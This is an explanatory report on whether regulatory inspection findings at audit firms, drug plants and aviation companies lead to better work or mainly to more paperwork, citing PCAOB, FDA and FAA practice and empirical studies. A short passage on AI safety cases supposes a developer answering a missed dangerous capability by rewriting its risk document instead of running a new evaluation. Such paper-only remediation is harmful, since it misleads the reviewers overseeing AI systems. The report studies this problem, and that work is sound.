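# Whether inspection findings improve the work inspected or mainly add records: evidence from auditing, drug manufacturing and aviation, and its bearing on AI safety reviews

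## What an inspection finding is and how three industries answer one

Governments inspect private organisations whose mistakes would hurt outsiders, including audit firms, drug factories, airlines and aircraft makers. A finding is an inspector's written statement that a piece of work, or the record of it, falls short of a requirement. Findings are meant to improve the work, and whether they do depends on how the organisation responds.

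An organisation can respond to a finding by changing its substantive work, the activity whose quality the inspection exists to protect, such as testing a figure in a company's accounts, filling a sterile vial or evaluating an AI model. It can also do more documentation work, which is producing, formatting and checking the records that show the substantive work took place. Most organisations do some of both. The proportions matter because an auditor who spends a day expanding a memo about an earlier test does no testing that day. The memo may not even need the auditor, since low-context staff, people who write or check records without knowing the work well enough to tell whether it is right, can assemble a complete file about a bad test. This report therefore asks whether findings change the substantive work or mainly add records.

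### Auditors of listed companies

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to oversee the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Under the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, inspectors visit a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 such companies, and most other firms at least once every three years. They choose which completed audits to review, some by risk and some at random, and the firm has no say in the choice. In those audits, they concentrate on areas that are complex, significant or repeatedly deficient. According to the *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021) from the Center for Audit Quality, a policy body for the audit profession, inspectors reviewed 366 audits at the annually inspected firms in 2019, choosing 71% by risk and 22% at random.

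A PCAOB inspector may find no sign in a retailer's audit file that the auditor tested the controls over the stock count. The inspector first asks the audit team, who may produce further papers. If that doesn't resolve the doubt, the firm receives a comment form, which describes the suspected deficiency, and may reply in writing. PCAOB staff then decide whether the matter belongs in the inspection report. The most serious deficiencies go into Part I.A, which covers cases where the Board believes the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. Less serious breaches of the standards go into Part I.B, and breaches of the independence rules go into Part I.C.

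The firm can still contest the finding. George Kramer, a lawyer who spent twelve years in the PCAOB's Office of General Counsel, describes the process in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). A firm has 30 days to challenge the draft report with the Board, which may change it, and up to 30 days after the final version to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for a review. This process is private, and the public sees the findings that remain, with each company's name replaced by a label such as "Issuer A".

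The firm that audited the retailer must consider whether the missing procedure undermines its opinion. It may do more audit testing, which corrects the audit; add documentation, which may correct only the file; or, in some cases, withdraw the opinion.

When deficiencies suggest a weakness in firm-wide quality control, the PCAOB puts its criticism in Part II of the report. By law, this part stays private for 12 months, and permanently if the firm satisfies the Board within that time. On 1 September 2026, for example, the PCAOB (2026) released private portions of two older reports because the problems had not been satisfactorily fixed within 12 months. But the PCAOB considers effort more than results when deciding whether to close a criticism. It asks in its remediation guidance whether the firm has acted in good faith, has "identified steps suited to the particular objective" and is making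 reasonable progress with them. Each firm chooses its own remedy. The Center for Audit Quality's examples are changes to tools, templates and methodologies, and additional training.

A new template may make auditors consider a control that the old one let them overlook, or it may just be one more form. Inspectors can find out which by returning to the same companies' audits and checking whether the weak areas have improved, as PCAOB procedure allows. CPA Practice Advisor reported that the Board's chair has proposed looking harder at how each firm manages quality as a whole, and making reviews of single audits a means of validation rather than the core of an inspection. Inspectors would then spend relatively less effort on individual audits.

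### A file that a stranger can follow

PCAOB inspectors review an audit after the auditor has signed, so they cannot watch procedures such as last year's stock count. They have to rely on the file and on what the people who did the work remember. *AS 1215*, the PCAOB's standard on audit documentation, gives more weight to the file. If it later appears that auditors may have skipped a procedure, the firm needs "persuasive other evidence" that they carried it out. Oral explanation alone does not qualify, though it may clarify something in writing.

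The standard's central requirement is that the file contain enough for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand what procedures the team performed, when, how extensively and with what results, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. That auditor must also be able to tell who did the work, who reviewed it, and on what dates. "Experienced" here means that the auditor understands auditing and has studied the company's industry.

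The Board adapted the idea from government auditing, where reviewers who had not worked on an audit had long checked it afterwards. In the 2004 appendix to the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, it gave two reasons for wanting such files, only the first of which concerns the quality of the audit itself. Good records improve the audit, because supervisors can review the work and next year's team can continue from it. Inspectors also need these records, because without them, the Board wrote, meaningful reviews "would be difficult or impossible".

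The Board at first wanted to presume, as a California statute does, that undocumented work was never done. It dropped this presumption after objections about its effect in lawsuits, but kept the rule on oral explanations. Some commenters also warned that an unqualified duty to document "would increase the volume of documentation but not the quality". The Board agreed that auditors need not record every conversation or interim conclusion, but maintained that a gap in the documentation is itself a breach.

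An auditor who ran the right test but documented it badly can leave the same gap in the file as an auditor who never ran it. The inspector writes a finding in both cases, and in the first case the correct fix is better paperwork.

Several rules make it harder to fill such a gap dishonestly. Auditors must keep information that contradicts their conclusions on significant issues. The Board does not generally accept a ticked and initialled checklist as the only proof that someone performed a procedure. The firm must close the file within 14 days of releasing its report, down from 45. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) explains the change partly as a way to reduce the time available for improper alteration. After the file closes, nobody may delete anything, and anyone who adds a paper must give a name, a date and a reason. These rules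 protect well against forged files but much less against a weak test that somebody has described well.

### Drug plants

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects plants at home and abroad that make drugs for the American market. Some inspections come before the approval of a new drug, and some follow complaints or earlier trouble. The rest are routine surveillance, for which the agency ranks plants by risk. The FDA cannot inspect every plant each year. In fiscal year 2019 it carried out about 1,700 inspections and had about 4,200 plants on its list, according to *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In fiscal year 2023, short of investigators, it carried out 1,065.

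FDA investigators can watch a filling line while it runs, which gives them an advantage over PCAOB inspectors. But for batches already in pharmacies, they depend on batch records, laboratory records and logbooks. At the end of the visit, the investigator goes through a Form 483 with the plant's managers, one observation at a time. The FDA instructs investigators to list only what they saw. The form is not a complete list of the plant's faults or a final ruling that the plant broke the law, and the company is responsible for looking for related problems that the investigator did not cite.

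No law requires the plant to reply, but lawyers writing on Mondaq advise companies to treat a reply as mandatory. The FDA's timetable explains this advice. Draft guidance from March recommends a single written response within 15 business days (FDA, 2026). Officials plan to study a timely response in detail before deciding what to do next, but they will not ordinarily delay a warning letter to read a late one. A plant that needs longer can send a plan and dates.

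The FDA wants this document to assess the risk to patients, investigate root causes, set out a plan of corrective action and include a way to check that the plan worked. It defines corrective action as "an action to eliminate the cause of a detected nonconformity" and to prevent a recurrence. In its example, a machine was improperly cleaned, and interviews reveal that staff use the same faulty cleaning procedure on other equipment, so the plant should look at all of that equipment and every drug made on it. A plant that only retrained one cleaner and filed the training certificate would have answered the observation without eliminating the cause.

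A consultant, a US agent or outside counsel may prepare the reply. Some consultants know sterile manufacturing very well, but a lawyer may not, and a polished reply from someone far from the production floor is purely documentation. As a partial remedy, the draft guidance recommends that the response identify its preparer and that an executive with the authority to commit resources sign it.

Inspected companies sometimes send regulators paperwork instead of fixing the problem. The FDA (2026) said in the notice announcing the draft that earlier responses had failed because they lacked relevant data, contained "excessive amounts of data" or did not address the root cause. The agency gave no count, so the notice does not show how common these failures are.

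If the violations are serious, the next step is usually a warning letter. Under FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual Chapter 4* (2024), a company can generally avoid the letter by completing an adequate correction, but not by promising one. Officials weigh the plant's history, the product's risk, the adequacy of the correction and whether the company has documented it well enough for them to judge. They verify the correction at the next inspection, which may be expedited or routine, and until then rely mainly on the plant's own account of it.

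A warning letter is advisory, and the FDA can skip it when a violation is flagrant, repeated or likely to injure someone. The FDA also has stronger measures. It can place a foreign plant on import alert, which lets border staff detain the plant's products without examining each shipment. It can also ask the Department of Justice to seek an injunction. FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual Chapter 6* (2021) lists new inspections among the preparations for such a case, so that the evidence is current. Companies often settle by agreeing to a court order, called a consent decree, which may keep a production line shut until outside experts and the FDA accept the repairs.

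### Airlines and aircraft makers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies more on ongoing supervision than on occasional visits. An airline needs an FAA certificate to carry passengers, and a manufacturer needs one to produce an approved design in quantity. FAA offices audit these companies for as long as they hold their certificates. Inspectors check whether a company's written procedures meet the rules, and then whether mechanics, crews and assembly workers follow them. Because inspectors can watch some of the work, they may catch departures from the procedures that they would miss if they only read files. They aren't present for most maintenance and assembly, so they read the sign-offs for that work.

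When an inspector finds a breach, the company has to identify the cause and correct it. Since 2015 the FAA has preferred to resolve honest mistakes through retraining or a rewritten procedure. It has reserved fines and certificate suspensions mainly for reckless or deliberate conduct and for companies that will not or cannot correct the problem. Companies can also avoid a penalty by reporting and correcting their own violations.

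Federal law also allows the FAA to appoint private persons to test, inspect and certify on its behalf. Under an arrangement called organization designation authorization, a manufacturer's own employees may do this work, as Boeing's did for the 737 MAX. These employees know the aircraft far better than most visiting inspectors could, but they are paid by the company whose work they judge, and the FAA supervises them partly by reading the records of their decisions.

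### Safety cases and risk reports

An outside reviewer can examine an AI developer's safety documents somewhat as an inspector examines an audit file. One such document is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in older industries such as nuclear power and railways have long written safety cases. Another is a risk report, a periodic document in which an AI developer argues how large the risks from its models are. A reviewer might find that an evaluation missed a dangerous ability, or that a paragraph overstates what the evaluation supports. The developer can correct an overstatement by rewriting the paragraph, but a missed ability requires a new evaluation, even if the developer may be tempted to rewrite the text instead.

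### Findings, records and outcomes

Research on inspection measures three things. The first is the number of findings, or the share of inspections that produce a serious one. The second is the amount of record-keeping, such as the pages in a file or the hours staff spend on documentation. The third is real-world outcomes, such as restatements (corrections of accounts a company has already published), drug recalls and aircraft accidents.

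In 2019, according to the Center for Audit Quality, 25% of the inspected audits at the largest firms had Part I.A deficiencies, and 1% had deficiencies that led to a restatement. The Center infers that for many deficiencies the reliability of the accounts "is not in question". That may be right, but according to the PCAOB's own procedures, inspectors often cannot tell whether the accounts are wrong, because they see only what the auditor kept and what the company published, and have no direct access to the company's managers or books. Some of the deficient audits may therefore have missed errors that nobody has found.

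Outcomes such as restatements and recalls can be misleading measures because inspections help to produce them. A PCAOB inspection sometimes raises an issue that leads a company to restate its accounts, and the GAO describes an FDA inspection that found possible cross-contamination and led to a recall of several products. A rise in restatements or recalls after tougher inspection may therefore be a sign that the inspections are working.

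The number of findings is the easiest of the three to obtain but the hardest to interpret. It can fall because auditors test more carefully, because they document the same tests more fully, or because inspectors become more lenient. It can also change depending on what is inspected. Between fiscal years 2019 and 2021, the share of FDA drug inspections that received the most serious classification rose from 13% to 30%, but the number that received it did not increase. The pandemic had stopped most routine visits, so a larger share of the remaining visits were to plants already under suspicion.

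The PCAOB's latest results are ambiguous in the same way. The Part I.A rate at the four largest firms dropped from 20% to 8% in a year. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) treats the decline as evidence of "meaningful progress" by the firms. Kramer suspects that political pressure on the regulator explains it, but concedes that any answer is speculative because the process is confidential. Neither explanation establishes how much of the decline reflects changes in the audits and how much reflects changes in the files.

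In principle, one can tell the explanations apart. If the work has improved, errors in the accounts should eventually become rarer, and an independent team that repeats a sample of the tests should find fewer mistakes. If only the files have improved, documentation hours should rise, but the repeated tests should turn up as many mistakes as before. If the inspectors have become more lenient, a second set of inspectors who apply the old criteria to the same files should report the findings that the first set left out.

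## Why a finding may produce more records instead of better work

An organisation that wants fewer findings next year will often find it easier to improve its records than its work. Economists and sociologists have given several reasons why organisations might choose the records, but there are equally serious reasons to expect them to improve the work. Some of the theories originally addressed other subjects, such as teachers' pay, and need some adapting before they apply to inspections.

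### Work that an inspector can and cannot measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) give the most exact account in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, a paper about paying workers who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Pay affects which tasks workers put effort into as well as how hard they work, so a strong reward for a measurable task can draw effort away from an unmeasurable one that matters more.

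An inspected firm is in the teacher's position, except that its reward is avoiding findings rather than pay. Keeping records is the task that is easy to measure. A missing signature is easy to spot, but a badly designed test of a company's inventory may look much like a good one in the file.

Suppose, as an invented example, that ten hours of substantive work remove one defect, while ten hours of documentation work remove four record gaps. An inspector notices 10% of defects and 80% of gaps. Ten hours of substantive work then prevent 0.1 expected findings (1 × 0.10), and ten hours of documentation work prevent 3.2 (4 × 0.80). A manager who wants only to minimize the number of findings will put every hour into documentation. Moving hours back to substantive work would make sense to the manager only if a defect finding mattered more than 32 times as much as a record finding.

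The answer depends heavily on what inspectors notice:

| Defects noticed | Record gaps noticed | Findings avoided by ten hours on the work | Findings avoided by ten hours on records | How many times worse a defect finding must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 0.1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.2 | 3.2 | 16 |
| 40% | 80% | 0.4 | 3.2 | 8 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4 |
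| 40% | 20% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

A regulator can lower the ratio from 32 to 8 by sending inspectors who recognise four times as many defects, or by telling existing inspectors to ignore three-quarters of the gaps they now report. The second option is cheaper but loses whatever inspectors might have learned from those gaps. Even if inspectors noticed everything, the ratio would still be 4, because a gap takes less time to close than a defect.

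Inspectors rank findings by seriousness. Training material from the Rochester Institute of Technology classes a mismatch between the documentation and what an operator does as a "minor" finding, which companies address after the serious ones. This ranking helps only if inspectors can tell defective work from a gap in the records. PCAOB inspectors often cannot, so a gap in the records may count as much as defective work.

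The example leaves out two things that favour improving the work over the records. First, a firm with eight gaps in its records closes them all in twenty hours, and after that it can only improve the work, unless each round of findings adds new forms that can be left incomplete. Second, firms have their own reasons to avoid defects. If each defect costs a firm more in lawsuits and lost customers than 3.1 record findings would, the firm is better off spending the ten hours on the work, even at the original detection rates. Many professionals also want to do the job properly.

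Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for that last motive by assuming that a worker will put in some hours for a fixed wage, because work is pleasant up to a point. They apply this assumption to a builder who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether he pays attention to detail, and the job is worthless without that attention. If every hour spent on speed is taken from careful work, the best contract has no bonus for finishing on time.

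The homeowner analogy is weak where it implies, if applied literally, that a regulator who can see only records should stop penalising gaps in them. The homeowner can rely on the builder to do some careful work unprompted, whereas governments inspect auditors and drug plants because they doubt that goodwill and ordinary business motives protect outsiders well enough.

Much also depends on whether the two tasks compete. When the second task cannot be measured, the best reward α for the first is

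α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured one. C₁₂ is how much more burdensome extra effort on one task makes further effort on the other, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as effort on it increases. r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in the measurement.

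If the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and the reward should be smaller. If the unmeasured task is also valuable enough, it can be right to penalise measured performance. C₁₂ is negative when doing one task makes the other easier, and the reward should then be larger. For example, an auditor who has to write down why a sample of twenty invoices is enough may realise that it isn't, in which case a penalty for omitting the explanation improves the audit as well as the file.

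### When procedures and practice drift apart

In the economists' model, the work suffers because people spend fewer hours on it. Sociologists have described organisations in which paperwork grows and the work continues much as before. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because society expects them to. These structures bring legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not they suit the daily work. The result is decoupling, where an organisation's actual practice diverges from its formal procedures. In such organisations, Meyer and Rowan wrote, "a logic of confidence and good faith" replaces coordination, inspection and evaluation.

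A drug plant can decouple its written procedures from its work in response to a finding without anyone lying. Suppose an investigator writes that the plant has no procedure for investigating failed laboratory tests. The plant adopts one, trains everybody in it, and keeps investigating failures as it always has. The next investigator asks for the procedure, and the plant provides it. The theory gives no reason to expect the work to get worse, only to stay the same, because nobody has taken hours away from the laboratory.

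Work that doesn't change after a finding may already be good. In their case study *Auditing Industrial Safety Management*, Bjelle and Sydnes found that companies kept people safe largely through operational experience, with few formal procedures. The auditors concentrated on formal documents and on evidence from higher levels of the organisation. An auditor who works this way may correctly report a missing document but learn little about the plant's safety.

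In *The Audit Society* (1999), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that audits also change the work itself. He traced the spread of auditing to political demands for accountability and control. To meet these demands, organisations turn performance into formal items an auditor can check, and in the process absorb the auditor's values. A plant might, for example, come to prefer investigations that close on time with a standard cause to those that stay open until somebody works out what happened. This is worse than decoupling because the investigations themselves change, not only the records.

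Power's thesis is hard to test because almost any new form can count as evidence for it. Maltby (2007), in *There is no such thing as audit society*, rejected it outright. Power (2021), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, refined it, arguing that the work of leaving an audit trail shapes people's habits so that they keep producing and extending such trails. He added that auditing does not inherently destroy value and may add to it. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, offers this model as an answer to his critics. The model is better at explaining why records persist than at predicting whether a particular finding will improve the work.

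Research on nursing homes suggests that staff may also follow the new procedure faithfully without making residents any better off. Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007), in *Regulating Aged Care*, call this ritualism, meaning that people keep to the prescribed means and lose sight of the goal. Their book draws on about three decades of research in the United States, England and Australia, according to a review by Aherne (2009).

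A care home might receive a finding because a resident has lost weight. Staff might then write a nutrition plan, chart every meal and hold a monthly review, all on schedule, while nobody sits with the resident long enough to help her eat. Unlike the decoupled drug plant, this home would be doing what its procedure requires, so closer checks on compliance would only produce more charting. In an opinion article, *Red tape in aged care shouldn't force staff to prioritise ticking boxes*, Sturmberg (2019) made a similar complaint about Australian homes, saying that fear of failing a review had shifted attention from care to paperwork. Auditors describe box-ticking in similar terms.

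### Safety work and the safety of work

*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) defines safety work as activity whose primary purpose is to manage safety, and the safety of work as the prevention of injury. Safety work includes training and meetings as well as documentation. The safety of work is very hard to demonstrate, so organisations offer evidence of safety work instead. Rae and Provan still see a use for safety work, because a company that did none could not convince outsiders that it was doing enough and might be unable to stay in business.

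The same two researchers gave a talk to a forum of Australian workplace inspectors, published as *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* (2020). Provan described the "Take 5", a pause in which a crew considers the hazards of a job before starting it. He said that once the company requires a written form, completing it becomes the task. The apprentice fills it in while sitting in the truck, the others set up the job, and then everyone initials it. Rae told the inspectors that a demand for proof is useful if meeting it makes a company more likely to manage the risk, and harmful if it takes people away from doing so. He had seen supervisors who once spent all day with their crews end up spending half the day on paperwork.

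These are anecdotes, but more systematic research has found a similar pattern. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals concentrated on administrative work, demonstrating safety and the social side of the job. They had more difficulty changing the physical workplace within their organisations, and often could not say what a task was for.

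Provan and Rae's podcast, The Safety of Work, discussed Ben Hutchinson's examination of 327 corrective actions from audits and the weak connection between audits and physical improvements in safety. His work bears more closely on findings than the ethnography does, because a corrective action is the organisation's response to a finding. It doesn't settle whether findings improve safety, since a rewritten procedure can also make people safer if they follow it.

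### How the paperwork could reach people who do not know the work

None of these theories requires the records to be written by staff who know little about the work. The following sequence is a hypothesis about how such staff might end up writing them.

An FDA investigator notices that a laboratory has no record of analysts checking a balance before they weigh samples, and writes this on a Form 483. The gap is easy to describe and verify. The plant wants to reply within the FDA's 15 business days. Only two analysts know the balance well, and both are busy testing batches, so the manager has a compliance team or an outside contractor write the reply.

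The compliance team writes a procedure, a form with eight boxes and a training record. For consistency, it extends the form to every instrument in the laboratory, including some to which half the boxes don't apply. The next investigator asks to see the forms and finds several blank boxes. That leads to another finding, which the compliance team is now the obvious group to answer, and still nobody has checked whether the balance weighs correctly.

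Some evidence supports individual steps. Rae told the inspectors' forum that companies in design-oriented industries already keep one team to manage compliance and another to manage safety. On the multiplication of forms, *Safety clutter* (Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) studied North American construction through three focus groups and fieldwork at 11 sites. It uses "clutter" to mean effort within a safety activity that takes up time without making the work safer. It draws on earlier research by Rae, which found that organisations add safety tasks more easily than they remove them.

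AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), a summary of the construction study, reports that companies often turned corrective actions after serious events into blanket requirements and applied them far beyond the original setting. One participant spent more than 90 minutes each morning on overlapping forms before starting work. A superintendent complained, "They just add stuff without actually seeing if it works or not." The researchers did not establish that clutter causes injuries, and forms come from accidents and client demands as well as from inspections.

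A manager may still be right to separate the two kinds of work. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that when many tasks are divided between two workers who put in different amounts of effort, it is best to give one worker the tasks that are hardest to monitor and the other the tasks that are easiest to monitor. The employer can then reward the second worker strongly without tempting the first away from the hard-to-monitor tasks. By this reasoning, a compliance team protects the substantive work, because if its staff close the four gaps, the specialist can spend all ten hours on the defect.

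This holds only if the record can be separated from the work. A clerk can file a calibration certificate, but somebody has to judge a company's estimate of its bad debts to explain why it is reasonable. A compliance writer must either question the specialist, which uses up the time that dividing the labour was meant to save, or write something plausible without understanding it.

The division also makes records less informative. When an analyst keeps her own log, a blank line is some evidence that she skipped the check. If someone else fills in the log from a template, a full page mainly shows that that person was diligent. The number of findings may fall while a clean file becomes a less reliable guide to the work.

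The sequence can stop at several points. The contractor may know sterile manufacturing better than the plant's staff do, or the manager may decide that the balance matters more than this week's batches. An investigator who asks the analyst to perform the check on the spot would learn more than she could from the forms. The construction study and the inspectors' forum each provide evidence for a step or two, but neither follows a single finding from the first visit to the next.

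### Why findings might improve the work after all

Deterrence theory assumes the same calculating manager as the worked example but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. A firm compares the cost of doing the work with the penalty for skipping it multiplied by the chance of being caught. Suppose a proper test costs $50,000 and an inspector would notice its absence one time in ten. Any penalty above $500,000 then makes the test the cheaper choice. A plant that loses access to the American market may lose far more than that, while a gap in a logbook may take an afternoon to deal with. A ratio of 32 between the two penalties is therefore quite possible. Deterrence theory and the multitask account differ largely over how often inspectors detect bad work and how often regulators impose the heavy penalties.

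Braithwaite and colleagues combine deterrence with persuasion in what they call a regulatory pyramid. The regulator starts with advice and escalates if nothing changes, with loss of the licence near the top of the pyramid. Firms take the advice more seriously because they know harsher measures may follow. The threat can also improve work before an inspection, and in firms that are never inspected.

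Another reason deterrence might work even when inspectors see only files is that a convincing record of work that never happened can be hard to invent. An auditor describing a stock count in enough detail for an experienced outsider needs item numbers, discrepancies and an account of how the team resolved them. If inventing all this takes nine hours and counting the stock takes ten, most people will count the stock. But if they can get acceptable wording from a template in ten minutes, they no longer have this reason to do the count.

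Staff can also learn from findings. An inspector who has visited fifty plants may recognise a fault that the staff of one plant have stopped noticing or never knew was a fault. In the FDA's example of the badly cleaned machine, cleaners who believed their procedure was sound would need information rather than a threat. But they can learn from the finding only if the inspector knows the work and the lesson reaches them. If a compliance team receives the finding and sends back a new form, the cleaners may learn nothing. The staffing hypothesis therefore weakens the learning account more than the deterrence account.

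Records can themselves improve work, which the formula allows for when C₁₂ is negative. Someone who writes down a reason may notice that it is a bad one. With a good batch record, a plant can work out which other vials passed through a faulty machine, and a supervisor can see from a signed entry whom to ask.

CPWR (2003), an American centre for construction research, followed the use of such records on a 12-storey office building in Washington, D.C. A contractor inspected the site monthly and later weekly, wrote up the hazards, and had subcontractors' foremen sign a form about them. Hazards appeared to fall substantially, but with only one building, it is impossible to separate the effect of the signatures from that of the frequent visits. Unlike the form in the apprentice's truck, this one concerned particular hazards, so the contractor could check at the next inspection whether they were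 still there.

### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

Independently repeating a sample of the tests would also help distinguish the theories. Defects should fall after a finding if deterrence or learning is at work. If the firm has decoupled its procedures from its practice, defects should stay about the same while procedures accumulate. If the multitask theory is right and documentation takes specialists' hours, defects should rise, most of all in the parts of the work that inspectors rarely notice. Extra clerical help would distinguish the last two theories, because it should improve the work if specialists were short of time but make little difference under decoupling.

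Deterrence and learning take effect at different times. A firm that fears a penalty should improve when it hears that an inspection is likely, before it receives any finding. A randomised trial can test this by varying the likelihood of inspection. A firm that lacked knowledge should improve only after it reads the finding, and should do so even if no penalty is attached. It should also apply the lesson where inspectors never look. For example, an audit firm that has learned to test stock counts properly will also do so for private clients, whose audits the PCAOB does not inspect.

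A regulator could test whether records help by dropping one record-keeping requirement at some sites and keeping it at others. At the sites without the requirement, errors should become more common if the record had made people think, and should take longer to find if it had made errors traceable.

Testing the staffing hypothesis requires knowing who wrote the reply and who now fills in the forms, which inspection reports seldom record. Researchers could compare how often the same defect returns after replies by specialists and after replies by others, allowing for the seriousness of the original finding. They could also plant an error in a completed record, such as an impossible balance reading, and ask the person who normally prepares the record to check it. Someone who knows how the balance works should notice the error, but someone who knows only the form would miss it because every box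 is full.

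## Statistical studies of inspected audit firms

To measure the effect of PCAOB inspections, researchers need similar audits that inspectors could not examine. The United States has almost none, because every firm that audits a listed company is open to inspection. Some economists have therefore studied audits abroad, where several governments blocked PCAOB inspections. Others have worked inside the PCAOB, using its confidential records of which audits it inspected and how many hours the same teams worked the next year.

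### Auditors the PCAOB could not reach

A foreign company that lists its shares in the United States needs an auditor registered with the PCAOB. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect these auditors in their home countries, but some governments forbade it. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign companies whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those whose auditors it could not. Where inspectors had access, auditors issued more going-concern opinions, which warn that a client may not survive the coming year. They also reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls more often, and the clients' profits showed fewer signs of manipulation. The two groups of auditors had looked similar before inspections began, so the later differences probably don't just reflect better auditors in the countries that allowed access.

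Researchers usually look for manipulation by measuring abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of a company's profit that it has not yet received in cash, such as sales on credit minus an estimate of what customers will never pay. Researchers predict a normal level of accruals from the company's circumstances and suspect that managers have manipulated the figures when the actual level is far from it.

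Krishnan, Krishnan and Song (2017), in *PCAOB International Inspections and Audit Quality*, tracked abnormal accruals around the PCAOB's first inspections of foreign audit firms. After an inspection, abnormal accruals were lower at the firm's US-listed clients than at companies in the same countries that had no US listing or whose auditors the PCAOB had not inspected. But auditors whose reports listed deficiencies improved no more than auditors whose reports listed none. If the findings had caused the improvement, the criticised auditors should have improved more, so it may have come from preparing for the inspection instead.

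Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017) reached a different view of the threat of inspection in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*. They studied companies from 55 countries that had no US listing but shared an auditor with companies that did. An auditor's first inspection improved these audits beyond the effect of the threat alone. PCAOB inspectors never look at these audits, so the improvement is consistent with auditors applying what they learned from inspection to other clients, although a local regulator may have been reviewing some of the same audits.

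In *Establishment of National Public Audit Oversight Boards*, Carson, Lamoreaux and colleagues (2025) studied the national bodies that countries worldwide have set up to inspect audit firms, and found that audit quality rose after their creation. They also found some evidence that publishing findings and enforcing the rules accounted for the gain, according to *Auditing the auditors*, an Amsterdam Business School interview about the research.

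### Whether investors noticed

Investors should react more strongly to a surprising profit figure if they trust it. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used this idea to study the introduction of inspections in the United States. The PCAOB did limited inspections of the four largest firms in 2003, began full inspections of large firms in 2004, and worked through the small firms over the following three years. For large firms, the comparison group was foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB had not yet inspected. For small firms, the researchers could compare auditors inspected early with those inspected late.

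Share prices responded more to unexpected earnings after inspections began, mainly at companies that reported a profit. The law that created the PCAOB also introduced audits of companies' internal controls, which alone might have reassured investors. But the increase in response was, if anything, larger at companies exempt from those audits. Gipper and Leuz held positions at the PCAOB. All three authors acknowledge that their method cannot identify why the response increased. Investors may have trusted accounts more because auditing had improved, or because they assumed it had.

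*Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (Shroff, 2019) found that when a foreign auditor received a report free of deficiencies, its clients raised extra outside capital worth 1.4% of their assets and increased investment by 0.5% of assets. The effects were larger in countries where no local regulator inspected auditors. An earlier version, which MIT Sloan summarised, used data from 35 countries between 2002 and 2014 and put the figures at 0.5% and 0.3%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Clients may also have benefited without any change in how auditors worked, if the reports simply showed lenders which auditors were already good.

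### More bad news for clients

Large listed companies need an audit of their internal controls as well as their accounts. A control might be a rule that whoever approves an invoice cannot also pay it. An auditor who finds a material weakness, meaning one that could let a serious error into the accounts, must issue an adverse opinion. These opinions became rarer between 2005 and 2009, and the SEC suspected that auditors were missing weaknesses. In 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to concentrate on whether auditors had enough evidence for their opinions on controls.

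DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, used this campaign to test whether criticism changes what auditors conclude. For each firm, they calculated the share of inspected audits with deficient work on controls, then examined the firm's later opinions for fiscal years 2010 to 2013. Their model compares each firm with itself over time and accounts for anything that affected all firms in a given year. The predicted chance that a client receives an adverse opinion rises from 2.0% to 5.2% as the firm's deficiency rate rises from the 10th percentile to the 90th.

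DeFond and Lennox's study comes closest, among studies of whole firms, to separating changes in the work from changes in the records. Auditors often complain that they did the test and only failed to document it. DeFond and Lennox point out that, if so, better documentation alone would not change an auditor's opinion of a client's controls. But criticised firms gave more adverse opinions to clients whose accounts contained material errors at the time, which suggests that the clients deserved them.

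A firm could not have satisfied the inspectors just by issuing more adverse opinions. None of the inspection reports in the sample criticised an auditor for withholding one, and firms that had issued more of them beforehand did not receive better inspection results. The inspectors mostly objected to the auditors' testing, which they found inadequate in 17% of inspected audits. In 2%, the auditor had misjudged how serious a known weakness was.

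Audit fees also rose after criticism, though only at the annually inspected firms. DeFond and Lennox take this as a sign of costly improvements to the work, but clients pay for time spent on documentation as well as on testing. The change in audit opinions is much better evidence of improvement than the change in fees.

Even the evidence from audit opinions is open to some doubt. Some of the improvement may have come from the paperwork itself, if having to justify a control made auditors think harder about it. Some auditors may also have become more nervous and lowered their threshold for an adverse opinion, although the result for misstated accounts is evidence against this being the main explanation. The study also covers only one part of the audit, at a time when the regulator had made that part a priority. DeFond and Lennox say in the version published in 2017 that earlier research had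 generally found little evidence that inspections improve American audits.

### Hours spent after a finding and after a pass

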